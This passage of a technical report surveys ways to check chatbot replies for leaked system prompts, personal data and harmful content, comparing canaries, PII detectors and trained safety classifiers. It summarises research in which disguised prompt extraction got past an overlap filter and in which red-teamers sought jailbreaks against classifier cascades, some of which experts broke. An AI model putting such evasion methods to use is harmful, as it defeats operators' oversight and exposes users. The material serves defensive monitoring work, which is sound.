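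| "Anything above £50 has to go to my boss first." | No | 0 |

All three replies disclose the limit. ROUGE-L catches the second because small changes of wording don't break the sequence, but neither rule catches the third. ROUGE-L can also miss partial copying. If a reply copies 20 words of a 200-word passage and has nothing else in common with it, the recall is only 0.1, so the operator should compare replies with short passages.

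Overlap rules cause false alarms that canaries don't. If the system prompt tells the chatbot to open with "Thank you for contacting us", the five-word rule will flag every reply that follows this instruction. The operator can exclude such phrases but has to find them first.

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that GOV.UK Chat uses to match questions with guidance, can catch some paraphrases. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) compares the embedding of each reply with that of the system prompt and flags the reply if they are similar enough. It sets the threshold to miss few leaks, which leads to more false alarms. A reply that legitimately explains what the chatbot can do may cause a false alarm because the system prompt probably says the same.

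Retrieved documents pose a more basic problem. Xie and colleagues argue that similarity can't reliably separate leaks from proper use, because a good answer draws on the same source as a leak. This seems right, since a chatbot that answers from a company's manuals is supposed to sound like them, whatever similarity threshold is set. The objection is weaker for system prompts, because few users need their exact wording.

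Overlap matching also works poorly against people who disguise a leak. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that withheld any reply sharing five consecutive words with the hidden prompt. The filter stopped every word-for-word leak from three models, including GPT-4. The researchers then had three other models alter the text in ways that an attacker could reverse. The filter still blocked almost all leaks from the smallest model, but on average 35% of prompts got past it with a larger model and 72% with the largest, Llama-2-chat-70B. This weakness matters less to an operator mostly worried about accidental leaks, because nobody disguises those.

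### Canaries in training data and in audits

Researchers also use canaries to test what a model has memorised from its training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" to the training data. They then ranked the planted number against all the possible alternatives by the probability the trained model gave each one. Their measure, exposure, is log₂ of the number of possibilities minus log₂ of the canary's rank. With a billion possible numbers, a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 29.9, while one halfway down the list has an exposure of 1. Google used this method to limit what Smart Compose, which suggests text as people write emails, could reveal from its training messages.

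This test uses the model's probabilities, so it can detect memorisation that never shows up in a reply. But *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results depend heavily on the design of the canaries. In one experiment, canaries that appeared twice in the training data had clearly raised exposure when other canaries appeared up to 64 times, but only baseline exposure when every canary appeared twice. A developer who ran only the second version could wrongly conclude that two appearances are always harmless.

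Auditors can also plant canaries in the material a model receives with a question. In *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a canary replaces one of the private examples in the prompt with a probability of 0.5, and the auditor tries to tell from the output whether it was there. An accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, indicates no leak, and 100% indicates a complete leak. Choi and colleagues tried random hexadecimal strings, rare words and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". The hexadecimal strings worked consistently well, except with one combination of model and question. Unlike an operator searching live replies, the auditors later learn which prompts contained a canary, so they can count their misses.

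*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether private details leak into summaries of conversations, which operators may use to study their traffic without reading transcripts. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations, gave each a 60% chance of containing canaries, such as invented email addresses, that stood in for personal details, and grouped the conversations by topic. One program summarised each group by quoting examples. Canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any (96.2%), but only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances leaked (2.8%). Each summary quoted only a few conversations, which left out most of the canaries but usually still exposed at least one.

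Mehta then withheld summaries of groups with fewer than 25 conversations and removed email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings by pattern matching. No canaries leaked after that, although the number of published summaries fell from 54 to 32. The patterns also covered strings that resembled the canaries, which makes the lack of leaks less impressive. Mehta counted only exact copies, so the count would also have missed a summary that identified someone by description.

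## Detecting personal data in every reply

A program has to recognise personal data in replies by its form or by the words around it, because an operator can't plant a canary in a real customer's phone number. Finding the data is easier than judging whether the user should have received it, because that often depends on facts that aren't in the reply.

### From patterns to language models

The detectors that need the least computation use regular expressions. GOV.UK Chat uses these to screen users' questions. A pattern finds nearly all email addresses because their form is so distinctive. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that replaces personal data in people's questions with invented values before the questions go to a chatbot. The program's patterns take about 0.25 milliseconds per question. They were right 98% of the time when they flagged something, but they found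 only 49% of the personal data, because names and most places have no fixed form.

The order of the patterns matters too. A pattern for five-digit US postcodes would match part of a nine-digit bank number, so the program looks for bank numbers first and doesn't let later patterns reuse the same characters.

Many official numbers include a check digit, which helps a program rule out other numbers of the same length. Payment cards use the Luhn test. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

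Developers often use the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 to test payment software. The program doubles the 4 and seven of the 1s, which gives 8 + 7 × 2 = 22. The other eight digits are all 1s and add 8. The total is 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes the Luhn check.

For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits makes the total a multiple of 10, so one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes. If the chatbot in the running example quoted random 16-digit order references in 10,000 replies a month, the Luhn test would remove about 9,000 false alarms and leave about 1,000, ten times the number of bad replies. The test also doesn't help when a chatbot reveals only the last four digits of a card.

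Words near the number can settle some of these cases. Under the rules in Hsu and Berlin's *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), where PII means personally identifiable information, "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" contains no card number, even though the digits are the test card number and pass the Luhn test. Simple programs approximate this by searching for particular words. Jathanna's program, for example, reports a driving licence number only if a phrase such as "license number" appears within 60 characters of it.

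However, people can disclose a number without naming it. Hsu and Berlin examined synthetic texts in eight languages that contained card, passport, driving licence, tax and social security numbers. Only 54% of the examples that both they and the dataset's makers counted as personal data included a word naming the kind of number. One German example contains a request for "your 6518154446209804" to pay diploma fees. That number also fails the Luhn checksum, so a detector that required either a valid checksum or the words "credit card" would miss it.

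Finding names usually requires a model trained on examples, such as a named-entity recognition (NER) model, which marks the phrases in a text that refer to people, places and organisations. When Jathanna added an NER model to the patterns, the share of personal data found rose from 49% to 95%. The model took about 25 milliseconds per question, so a million texts of that length would take about seven hours on one computer.

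Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines these four methods. It finds candidates by matching patterns and gives each one a confidence score. If the format has a checksum, Presidio uses it to confirm or reject the candidate. A related word nearby raises the score. An NER model adds names and places. Presidio then reports every candidate that scores above the operator's threshold.

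A token classifier is a single model that learns to recognise many kinds of personal data. It gives each token a label, such as "start of a phone number" or "not personal data", and a program joins neighbouring labels into complete details. OpenAI's Privacy Filter (2026), which anyone can download, works this way, with eight broad categories. It doesn't count organisations' phone numbers as private, whereas Hsu and Berlin's own token classifier reports those too and lets the operator decide which ones matter. Their model is also much smaller, and on the same graphics processor it took a median of 20 milliseconds per text, compared with 174 for Privacy Filter.

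Token classifiers find only the categories they have learned. GLiNER, a family of span models, instead compares short stretches of text with category names that the operator supplies, such as "employee number". The operator can add a category without retraining the model, although the model may not detect it well. The standard design processes the category names again with every text, which takes extra time. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a version that can process the names once and store the result.

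The method that needs the most computation is to ask a general language model to list the personal data in a reply. The operator can explain in ordinary words what counts as personal data, but Jathanna estimates that a language model running on consumer hardware takes 1 to 10 seconds per question. An operator can also use a language model to train a detector that needs less computation. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini label 1.12 million texts from 77 public datasets according to detailed written definitions, then trained their small model on the labeled texts.

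### Five detectors on the same thousand records

Studies of these detectors usually report F1, which combines precision (P) with sensitivity, or recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The check in the running example had a precision of 40% and a sensitivity of 80%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.53. F1 is always nearer to the lower of the two, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything or only the most obvious cases. Most of these studies count each mention of personal data separately, and a single reply may contain several.

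In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared detectors from each of the main families. They used a language model to write 13,427 synthetic records, including emails, chat transcripts and log entries, in 25 languages, with 324,078 labelled mentions of 51 types of personal data. They varied nine properties of the records, such as language, length and subject. Covering every combination would have required 10.9 million records, so they planned a much smaller set in which every pair of values would occur together at least once. After they removed faulty records, 98.2% of the pairs remained.

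They then ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. For the main score, a detection counted as correct if it had the right type and overlapped the labelled words. The stricter score in the table also required the same start and end.

| Detector | Method | F1, any overlap | F1, exact boundaries | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and NER | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
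| GLiNER | Span model | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Token classifier | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

The most sensitive data includes religion, health, ethnicity, sexual orientation and criminal offences, most of which have no fixed form. Presidio found 7% of the mentions of this data, Privacy Filter found 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio found 23% of the mentions of the least sensitive data, such as cities and job titles. Privacy Filter's 57% slightly overstates its ability, because much of it came from broad labels for account and identity numbers, and the model still had difficulty with categories such as religion.

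The gap was even larger for partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 2% of them, GPT-4.1 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 84%. All the detectors missed masked text such as "[NAME]" more often than complete details, but masked text reveals little to the user, so an operator can probably accept those misses.

Exact boundaries matter if the operator wants to mask a detail and leave the rest of the reply readable, but much less if the operator only wants to flag the whole reply. A detector may flag a reply correctly even if it misses most of the details in it. The REDACT records contain 24 mentions of personal data on average, so a detector has many chances to flag each record, but it has only one chance with a reply that leaks a single phone number.

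Vats and colleagues haven't shown that the same ranking holds for real text. They also acknowledge that the language models may have found sensitive details easily because the synthetic records stated them plainly. A real reply might only imply an illness, for example by mentioning a weekly appointment at a dialysis unit.

People also disagreed about how sensitive a detail was. Two annotators agreed on 90.5% of the details they checked, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement. The exact recall on the most sensitive data therefore depends on debatable labels, although a gap as large as the one between 0.07 and 0.77 probably doesn't.

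### Why Presidio scores 0.14 on one test and 0.89 on another

Researchers have published several scores for Presidio besides the one on REDACT. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) combined ten public datasets and tested eight systems on English text. Presidio came first with an F1 of 0.139. Jathanna measured 0.89 for Presidio on the 11 types of personal data that both it and SurrogateShield detect. *CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) tested Presidio on requests for advice and found 0.51 on synthetic requests and 0.56 on Reddit posts.

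| Test | Text | What counts as correct | Presidio's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIIBench | Ten datasets, in English | Exact boundaries and type | 0.14 |
| REDACT | Synthetic records in 25 languages | Any overlap and the right type | 0.20 |
| CAPID, synthetic | Synthetic requests for advice | Overlap, whatever the type | 0.51 |
| CAPID, Reddit | 150 excerpts from Reddit | Overlap, whatever the type | 0.56 |
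| SurrogateShield | 1,124 synthetic questions in English | The exact text, for 11 types | 0.89 |

Detectors score low on PIIBench partly because some of its labels have nothing to do with personal data. In one of its ten sources, the labels mark items in company accounts, such as revenue and assets. These items make up 29% of the labelled mentions in the collection and 873 of the 3,383 in the test. A detector that labelled the personal data perfectly but ignored the company accounts would have a recall of 74% and an F1 of 0.85.

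Presidio's F1 for email addresses was 0.13 on PIIBench but over 0.99 in Jathanna's test. Jha also reports that Presidio doesn't cover IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network, while Jathanna found that it detected 97% of them. Email addresses are about the easiest personal data to recognise, so a mismatch in how the PIIBench evaluation aligned labels or positions is a more likely explanation than Presidio failing to recognise them. For example, PIIBench keeps "PERSON" and "NAME" as separate types and counts a person's eye colour as "PERSON". Its results show that combining datasets is hard, but they are weak evidence that Presidio misses most personal data.

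To isolate the effect of labels, Hsu and Berlin scored the same detector output against both their own labels and the original ones. On one dataset, their detector found 92% of social security numbers according to their own labels but only 24% according to the original ones. The original labels included many numbers without any context to show what they were. For instance, they marked "YV9022888" as a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Hsu and Berlin asked two language models to judge a sample of these disagreements across five categories. One model's judgments matched the new labels in 68% of cases and the other's in 72%, so the new labels are probably better but still open to dispute.

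Where a detector marks the start and end of a detail can matter just as much. Minko and colleagues tested their models on synthetic Russian text in which each full address was labelled as one item. One model usually reported the city, street and flat separately, and its F1 for addresses was 0.005. After a program joined the pieces, the score rose to 0.659. The same processing reduced another model's F1 for names from 0.83 to 0.52. An operator that only wants to know whether a reply contains an address doesn't need to join the pieces.

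Detection accuracy also varies by language. Hsu and Berlin's detector found all the English card, social security and tax numbers covered by both sets of labels, but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. Simple rules can also struggle outside English. In Minko and colleagues' Russian test, the rules had a perfect F1 for email addresses but only 0.60 for phone numbers and 0.50 for passport numbers.

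Detectors score highest on data made to suit them. SurrogateShield had an overall F1 of 0.989 on questions that Claude Sonnet wrote to Jathanna's specification, which named the types of personal data to include. Jathanna also used these questions to choose some of the program's thresholds, and acknowledges that this may make the results too optimistic. Scores can fall on text that is less like the training data. One of Ponomarenko and colleagues' models had an F1 of 0.96 on synthetic texts similar to its training data, but 0.82 on the Reddit posts.

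These F1 scores don't show how many false alarms an operator should expect from ordinary replies, most of which contain no personal data. To get closer to real use, Hsu and Berlin set their thresholds on 100,000 real chatbot conversations so that each category caused false alarms in at most 0.1% of them. At that rate, a single category could still produce about 1,000 false alarms a month in the running example. An operator would therefore learn more from a few hundred of its own labelled replies than from any public test's ranking.

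### Whose address is it?

Suppose a delivery company's chatbot replies, "Your parcel will go to 14 Mill Lane, Leeds." The reply is correct and useful if the user lives there, but it is a leak if the chatbot has opened another customer's order. Even a perfect address detector would flag the reply in both cases, because it only detects whether the reply contains an address.

Such harmless flags could easily outnumber the useful ones. If 50,000 of the million replies in the running example repeated a user's own details and 20 revealed somebody else's, a detector that recognised them all would produce 50,020 flags, and only 0.04% of these would be for bad replies. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the harmless replies also contain personal data.

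Ponomarenko and colleagues' system takes some account of context. It removes personal data from a user's message before the message goes to an outside language model, but keeps the details needed to answer. In one of their examples, a warehouse supervisor with chronic back pain, two children and a home in Springfield asks how to reduce fatigue after long shifts. The system should keep the job and the back pain and hide the town and the children.

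The researchers generated texts like this with language models and had five people correct the labels. The annotators counted a detail as relevant only if answering the question without it would be impossible or very difficult. After training on 2,107 examples, a model with 8 billion parameters correctly judged the relevance of 93% of the details it found in the synthetic test texts and 80% of those in the Reddit posts. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was 84% and 69%, respectively. The researchers wrote the questions for 100 of the 150 Reddit posts themselves, because judging relevance for real questions often required expert knowledge.

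A model can learn to use the question as well as the personal data, but relevance to the question is different from permission to reveal the data, and a check on replies has to account for permission. If someone asks a chatbot for a former partner's new address, the address is highly relevant, but the chatbot shouldn't reveal it. Conversely, a reply that unnecessarily mentions the user's own postcode is clumsy but usually harmless.

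To check whether a user may see a personal detail, the program has to identify the user. If users sign in, it can compare each detail in a reply with the user's account. It should put the details into a standard form first, so that "07700 900123" matches "+44 7700 900123". It can also allow details that the user typed earlier in the conversation, and phone numbers from a list of published business contacts, then flag the rest. In the WhatsApp case described earlier, that list would include the rail company's helpline but not the stranger's mobile number.

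If these comparisons removed 99% of the 50,000 harmless flags and kept all 20 leaks, 520 flags would remain, and about 4% of them would be leaks. A few people could read 520 replies a month. However, the program would need access to customers' accounts, which creates another privacy risk.

The comparisons can also be wrong. A carer may be allowed to see a patient's address that isn't in the carer's own account, and a chatbot that works without sign-in has no account to check. Letting through details that the user typed can also hide a leak. If a user asks, "Does Anna Kowalska live at 14 Mill Lane?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, she does", the reply contains no address but confirms one. To catch this, the program has to analyse the question along with the reply and check that the user isn't Anna.

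### Details that identify someone only in combination

A chatbot can also identify a person gradually, without giving a name or number. Suppose an employee asks a company's personnel chatbot about absences. The chatbot first replies that someone in the Leeds office is on long-term sick leave, then that this person joined in March, and later that they work in payroll. If 12 of the 200 people in Leeds joined in March, and only one of those 12 works in payroll, the three replies together reveal who is on sick leave. A detector that reads each reply separately may pass all three.

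One way to measure this is *k-anonymity*, which Jathanna takes from the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney. A set of details is k-anonymous if at least k people match all of them. In the example, k falls from 200 to 12 and then to 1. A program could collect the details from all the replies in a transcript and flag the transcript when fewer than, say, five people match. It would need a list of the people who could match, which a personnel department has but the operator of a public chatbot usually doesn't.

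Without such a list, a program can look for combinations of personal details known to be risky. SurrogateShield looks for ten of them. The most revealing is a US postcode with a date of birth and a gender, which Sweeney estimated is enough to identify 87% of the US population.

A rough calculation shows how birth date, gender and postcode can identify so many people. About 80 years of birth dates and two genders give around 58,400 combinations. If a postcode area has 8,000 residents spread evenly across them, the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)^7,999, or about 87%. The close match with Sweeney's figure is partly luck, since real areas vary in size and ages aren't evenly spread.

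Fixed combinations can't cover everything that might identify a person. Jathanna's example is someone who mentions being the only radiologist at a particular regional hospital, which identifies them without any of the usual identifiers. SurrogateShield doesn't detect this kind of disclosure, nor can it link harmless-looking details from separate questions. A check on a chatbot's replies has the same difficulty when a user asks questions on different days. To detect the combination, the program would have to link the transcripts to the same user and keep a record of what the chatbot had already revealed.

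## Scoring every reply with a trained risk classifier

A program usually has to learn to detect harmful text from examples, because there is no exact test for it and it often contains no telltale word. Risk classifiers learn this way to recognise categories such as violence, fraud or self-harm. They work best for harms that an operator can define in advance and that look much the same from one chatbot to the next.

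### From a written policy to a score

The developers of a classifier first write a policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic method in which the policy is a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should flag and what it should pass. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes common medications and school chemistry. Adding training examples based on the harmless list improved the detection of harmful text by more than 40%, because the classifier learned the boundary between harmful and harmless text more precisely.

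To get training examples, Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write questions and answers for each item on both lists. They filtered out accidental refusals, translated and paraphrased the rest to add variety, and included harmless conversations from contractors. When the policy changes, the developers can generate new examples instead of paying people to label thousands of texts again. Other developers start from labelled collections. Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard classifiers on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation.

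Next, the developers train a language model on the examples. To get a score, they can ask the model a question such as "Is this harmful?" and look at the probabilities of the possible answers. *DARWIN* (2026) uses Google's ShieldGemma this way, and counts a text as unsafe if "Yes" is more probable than "No". Developers can also add a small layer to the model that outputs a single number, z, called a logit. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of −4 gives about 0.02.

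Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds by trying many and keeping those that caught the most harmful exchanges within set limits on false alarms. The classifiers could cause extra false alarms in at most 0.5% of multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The limit was 5% for single questions and for OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that often trigger refusals.

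### Judging the question and the reply together

WildGuard, an open classifier, reads the user's request and the chatbot's reply in one pass. The request gives context for a reply such as "Yes, leave it in a sealed container overnight", which could be about bread dough or a poison, and the reply shows whether the chatbot refused. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *WildGuard* lists three separate results: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. An operator counting bad replies needs the third, since refusing a harmful request is usually a success.

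Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for questions and another for replies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the question first and then scores the reply in the context of the question. To compare the two designs, they paid people to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Succeeding on more than five of the eight counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries with the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 with the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

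Finding only two vulnerabilities could be due to chance, though. At the old rate, the testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about 21% of the time. A better reason to prefer the exchange classifier is that some replies only make sense alongside the question. But it needed about 50% more computation than the old pair, because a larger model now read the replies.

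### Scoring a reply while the chatbot is writing it

Anthropic's reply classifiers update the score after every token, so that a streamed reply can be stopped before much harmful text appears. *PGuard* (2026), which attaches a classifier to open models, scores the reply every ten tokens in its tests. This takes less computation, but a few more tokens may reach the user before the next score.

Training such a classifier is awkward because the label applies to the whole exchange. A harmful reply and a good one may both begin "Chemists have studied this reaction for decades", and the classifier shouldn't treat that sentence as harmful just because some replies that begin with it later become harmful.

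In the 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to predict the label of the full reply from each partial one. During training, they gradually replaced the score at each token with the highest score so far. Using the highest score matches how the system works in use, because stopping a reply is final. If the scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.91 and 0.40 and the threshold is 0.5, the system stops the reply at the third token, so the lower fourth score has no effect.

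However, a single odd token can stop a good reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging the logit over 16 tokens in training. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 10. That token alone would score almost 1, but the average logit is (15 × −4 + 10)/16, or about −3.1, which gives a score of 0.04. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it stores only one number.

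They also weighted each position's training error in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged logit. A position with a logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The harmless opening of a harmful reply has a low logit, so it barely affects training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless reply is penalized heavily.

Sharma and colleagues examined about 10,000 replies to attempts to get round the safeguards, to test whether the 2025 system stopped replies early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 1.17% the user would already have seen harmful information when the reply stopped. In an earlier trial, a programming error in the software around the classifier let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

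### Open classifiers that an operator can run

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) established the usual design for open classifiers. The model receives a list of categories along with the text and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the categories that apply. Meta and other companies have since released many more models. The table lists versions that appear in *DARWIN*, *PGuard* and *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems for supervising language models. The number of parameters, in billions (B), roughly indicates how much computation a model needs.

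| Family | Developer | Recent version | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama Guard 4, 12B | Successor to the 2023 model |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Gen and Stream, 8B | Has a "controversial" label; Stream scores unfinished replies |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | Version 3, 8B | Labels the question and the reply |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 4.1, 8B | Family includes checks against retrieved documents |
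| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | Reason, 8B | Gives a category first and can then explain it |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20B | Applies a policy written by the operator |

A higher version number doesn't always mean a better text classifier. ShieldGemma 2, which *SafePyramid* (2026) lists among its references, moderates images.

Models of this size usually need a graphics processor. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that they take on the order of seconds on an ordinary processor. Smaller designs include GLiGuard, which has 0.3 billion parameters according to *Opir* (2026).

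The families are hard to rank because their categories differ. *UniGuard* (2026) converts every model's labels to "safe" or "unsafe" to make them comparable, but the conversion can affect the ranking. For example, *PGuard* counts Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. If it counted that label as safe, the same model would miss more harmful text and raise fewer false alarms. An operator should therefore compare the category definitions with its own policy before comparing scores.

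### What Anthropic's first system achieved

The strongest evidence for checking everything with a classifier comes from Anthropic's two systems, because the company tested them against determined attackers and measured their effect on real traffic. Both target a narrow range of very serious harms, mainly help with weapons that could kill many people. Anthropic built them to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field.

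Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it. About 183 took an active part, and none found a universal jailbreak in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of attempts. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which made it far too strict for normal use.

The researchers then built a more practical system for chemical weapons, with classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fairly small model. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attempts to obtain forbidden information, compared with 14% for the chatbot without classifiers. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. The small trained classifiers also caught more attempts, caused fewer extra refusals and used less computation than a larger model that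 received only written instructions. However, the human testers spent their 3,000 hours attacking the stricter prototype, so their results don't apply to this version.

The system added an estimated 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chatbot, mostly from reading the users' side of the conversation. In the sample used for the estimate, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average reply about 600, so replies made up only 3% of the text that the classifiers read. Checking replies alone would have required much less computation but left out context that later proved useful.

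False alarms were much more common in chemistry than elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues ran the classifiers on chemistry questions from two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the harder, graduate-level GPQA, and on chemistry-related conversations from WildChat.

| Text | Share blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (extra refusals) |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
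| Chemistry-related WildChat conversations | 3.4% (extra refusals) |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The problem is hard to see in the average over all traffic because few people ask a general chatbot about advanced chemistry. If a university used the same classifiers in a chemistry tutoring chatbot, they might block a quarter of the hardest questions students asked.

### A cheap first stage and a second opinion

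Most exchanges are obviously harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. A two-stage system, or cascade, runs a small classifier on every exchange and a larger one only on those the first flags as suspicious. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it only sends exchanges to the second stage.

If the first stage uses c₁ units of computation per exchange, the second uses c₂, and the first passes a share f of exchanges to the second, the average computation per exchange is c₁ + f × c₂. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much computation as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting c₂ to 1 gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the cascade used less than half as much computation as running the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for about 77% of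 the cascade's computation.

To save more computation, they replaced the small classifier with a *linear probe*. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a logit. The chatbot has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

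In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the first stage now uses almost no compute, the average compute is about 0.055 × c₂, compared with 0.43 × c₂ for the earlier cascade. This is close to the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The second stage doesn't simply overrule the probe. The system combines the two logits:

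z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined result is −0.7 and the score is 0.33. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In the tests, the probe and a separate classifier gave less similar scores than two separate classifiers did. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

A cascade can also miss bad replies that the second stage would have caught. If the probe sends the second stage 95 of the 100 bad replies in the running example, and the second stage catches 90% of those, the system flags about 86. Improving the second stage cannot raise that number above 95. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to send almost every harmful reply to the second stage, even if most of what it sends is harmless.

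Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers. If the previous generation added about 24% to the chatbot's computation, as the 2025 system did, the new one would add a little under 1%. This estimate is rough because the earlier systems used different models. An operator that rents a chatbot model over the internet usually can't see the model's activations, so it would need a small separate classifier as its first stage.

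Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. None of them found a way to make it answer all eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One vulnerability is too few to calculate a precise rate, but the three newer designs together had eight in about 993,000 attempts, compared with around 19 expected at the old rate. That is fairly good evidence of progress, though the questions and payments changed between tests. Experts working outside the payment scheme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, so the test results don't show that the systems are unbreakable.

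### What a flag rate says about false alarms

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in a "shadow deployment", scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside the live service. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement.

The two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, with classifiers for chemical weapons only. The 0.05% was the share of queries flagged in a month by a system that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also give a production rate of 0.073% for their version of the previous generation, and by that comparison the flag rate fell by about a third. Their exchange classifier and first cascade had lower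 rates still, of 0.038% and 0.036%, so the final design flags slightly more queries but uses less computation and probably protects better.

Both rates are flag rates, meaning the share of all exchanges that the system flags, rightly or wrongly. A false-alarm rate is the share of good exchanges that it flags. A classifier with a flag rate of 0.05% would flag 500 of the million replies in the running example, but those 500 could include all 100 bad replies or none of them.

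| | All bad replies flagged | No bad replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 500 | 500 |
| Bad replies among them | 100 | 0 |
| False alarms | 400 | 500 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% |

When bad replies are this rare, the flag rate is a good upper estimate of the false-alarm rate, because even 500 wrong flags are only 0.05% of the good replies. This helps an operator worried about annoying its users, but the flag rate doesn't distinguish a perfect detector from a useless one. The exam questions in the 2025 tests are all harmless, so their flag rate is a false-alarm rate.

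### Scores for each part of a policy

A reviewer can't tell from a single "harmful" score what is wrong with a reply. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes open classifiers that return a verdict, the part of the policy that applies and a confidence score for it. They check only users' questions, and *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B*, the page for the smaller model, recommends using it alongside a separate check on output. A classifier that checks replies could return the same three outputs.

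The written policy has 46 parts, which the developers divided into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they generated harmful questions and harmless ones on the same topic with similar vocabulary. A question about setting a building on fire might have a counterpart about how investigators recognise arson. Because both questions could contain a word like "accelerant", the classifier has to learn to tell them apart by what the user is asking for. The subcategories mainly organise the training data, and the classifier assigns labels from a broader set of 75.

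Each label has its own threshold, so an operator can treat risks differently. It could automatically block a question with a high score for cybercrime, and send a less certain case of regulated advice, such as legal or medical advice, to a person. The operator can also count mistakes by category and correct one category without changing the others. If reviewers find that 90% of the flags for financial advice are wrong but only 20% of those for cybercrime, the operator can raise the threshold for financial advice or rewrite that part of the policy. If there were only a single score, raising its threshold would also let more cybercrime through.

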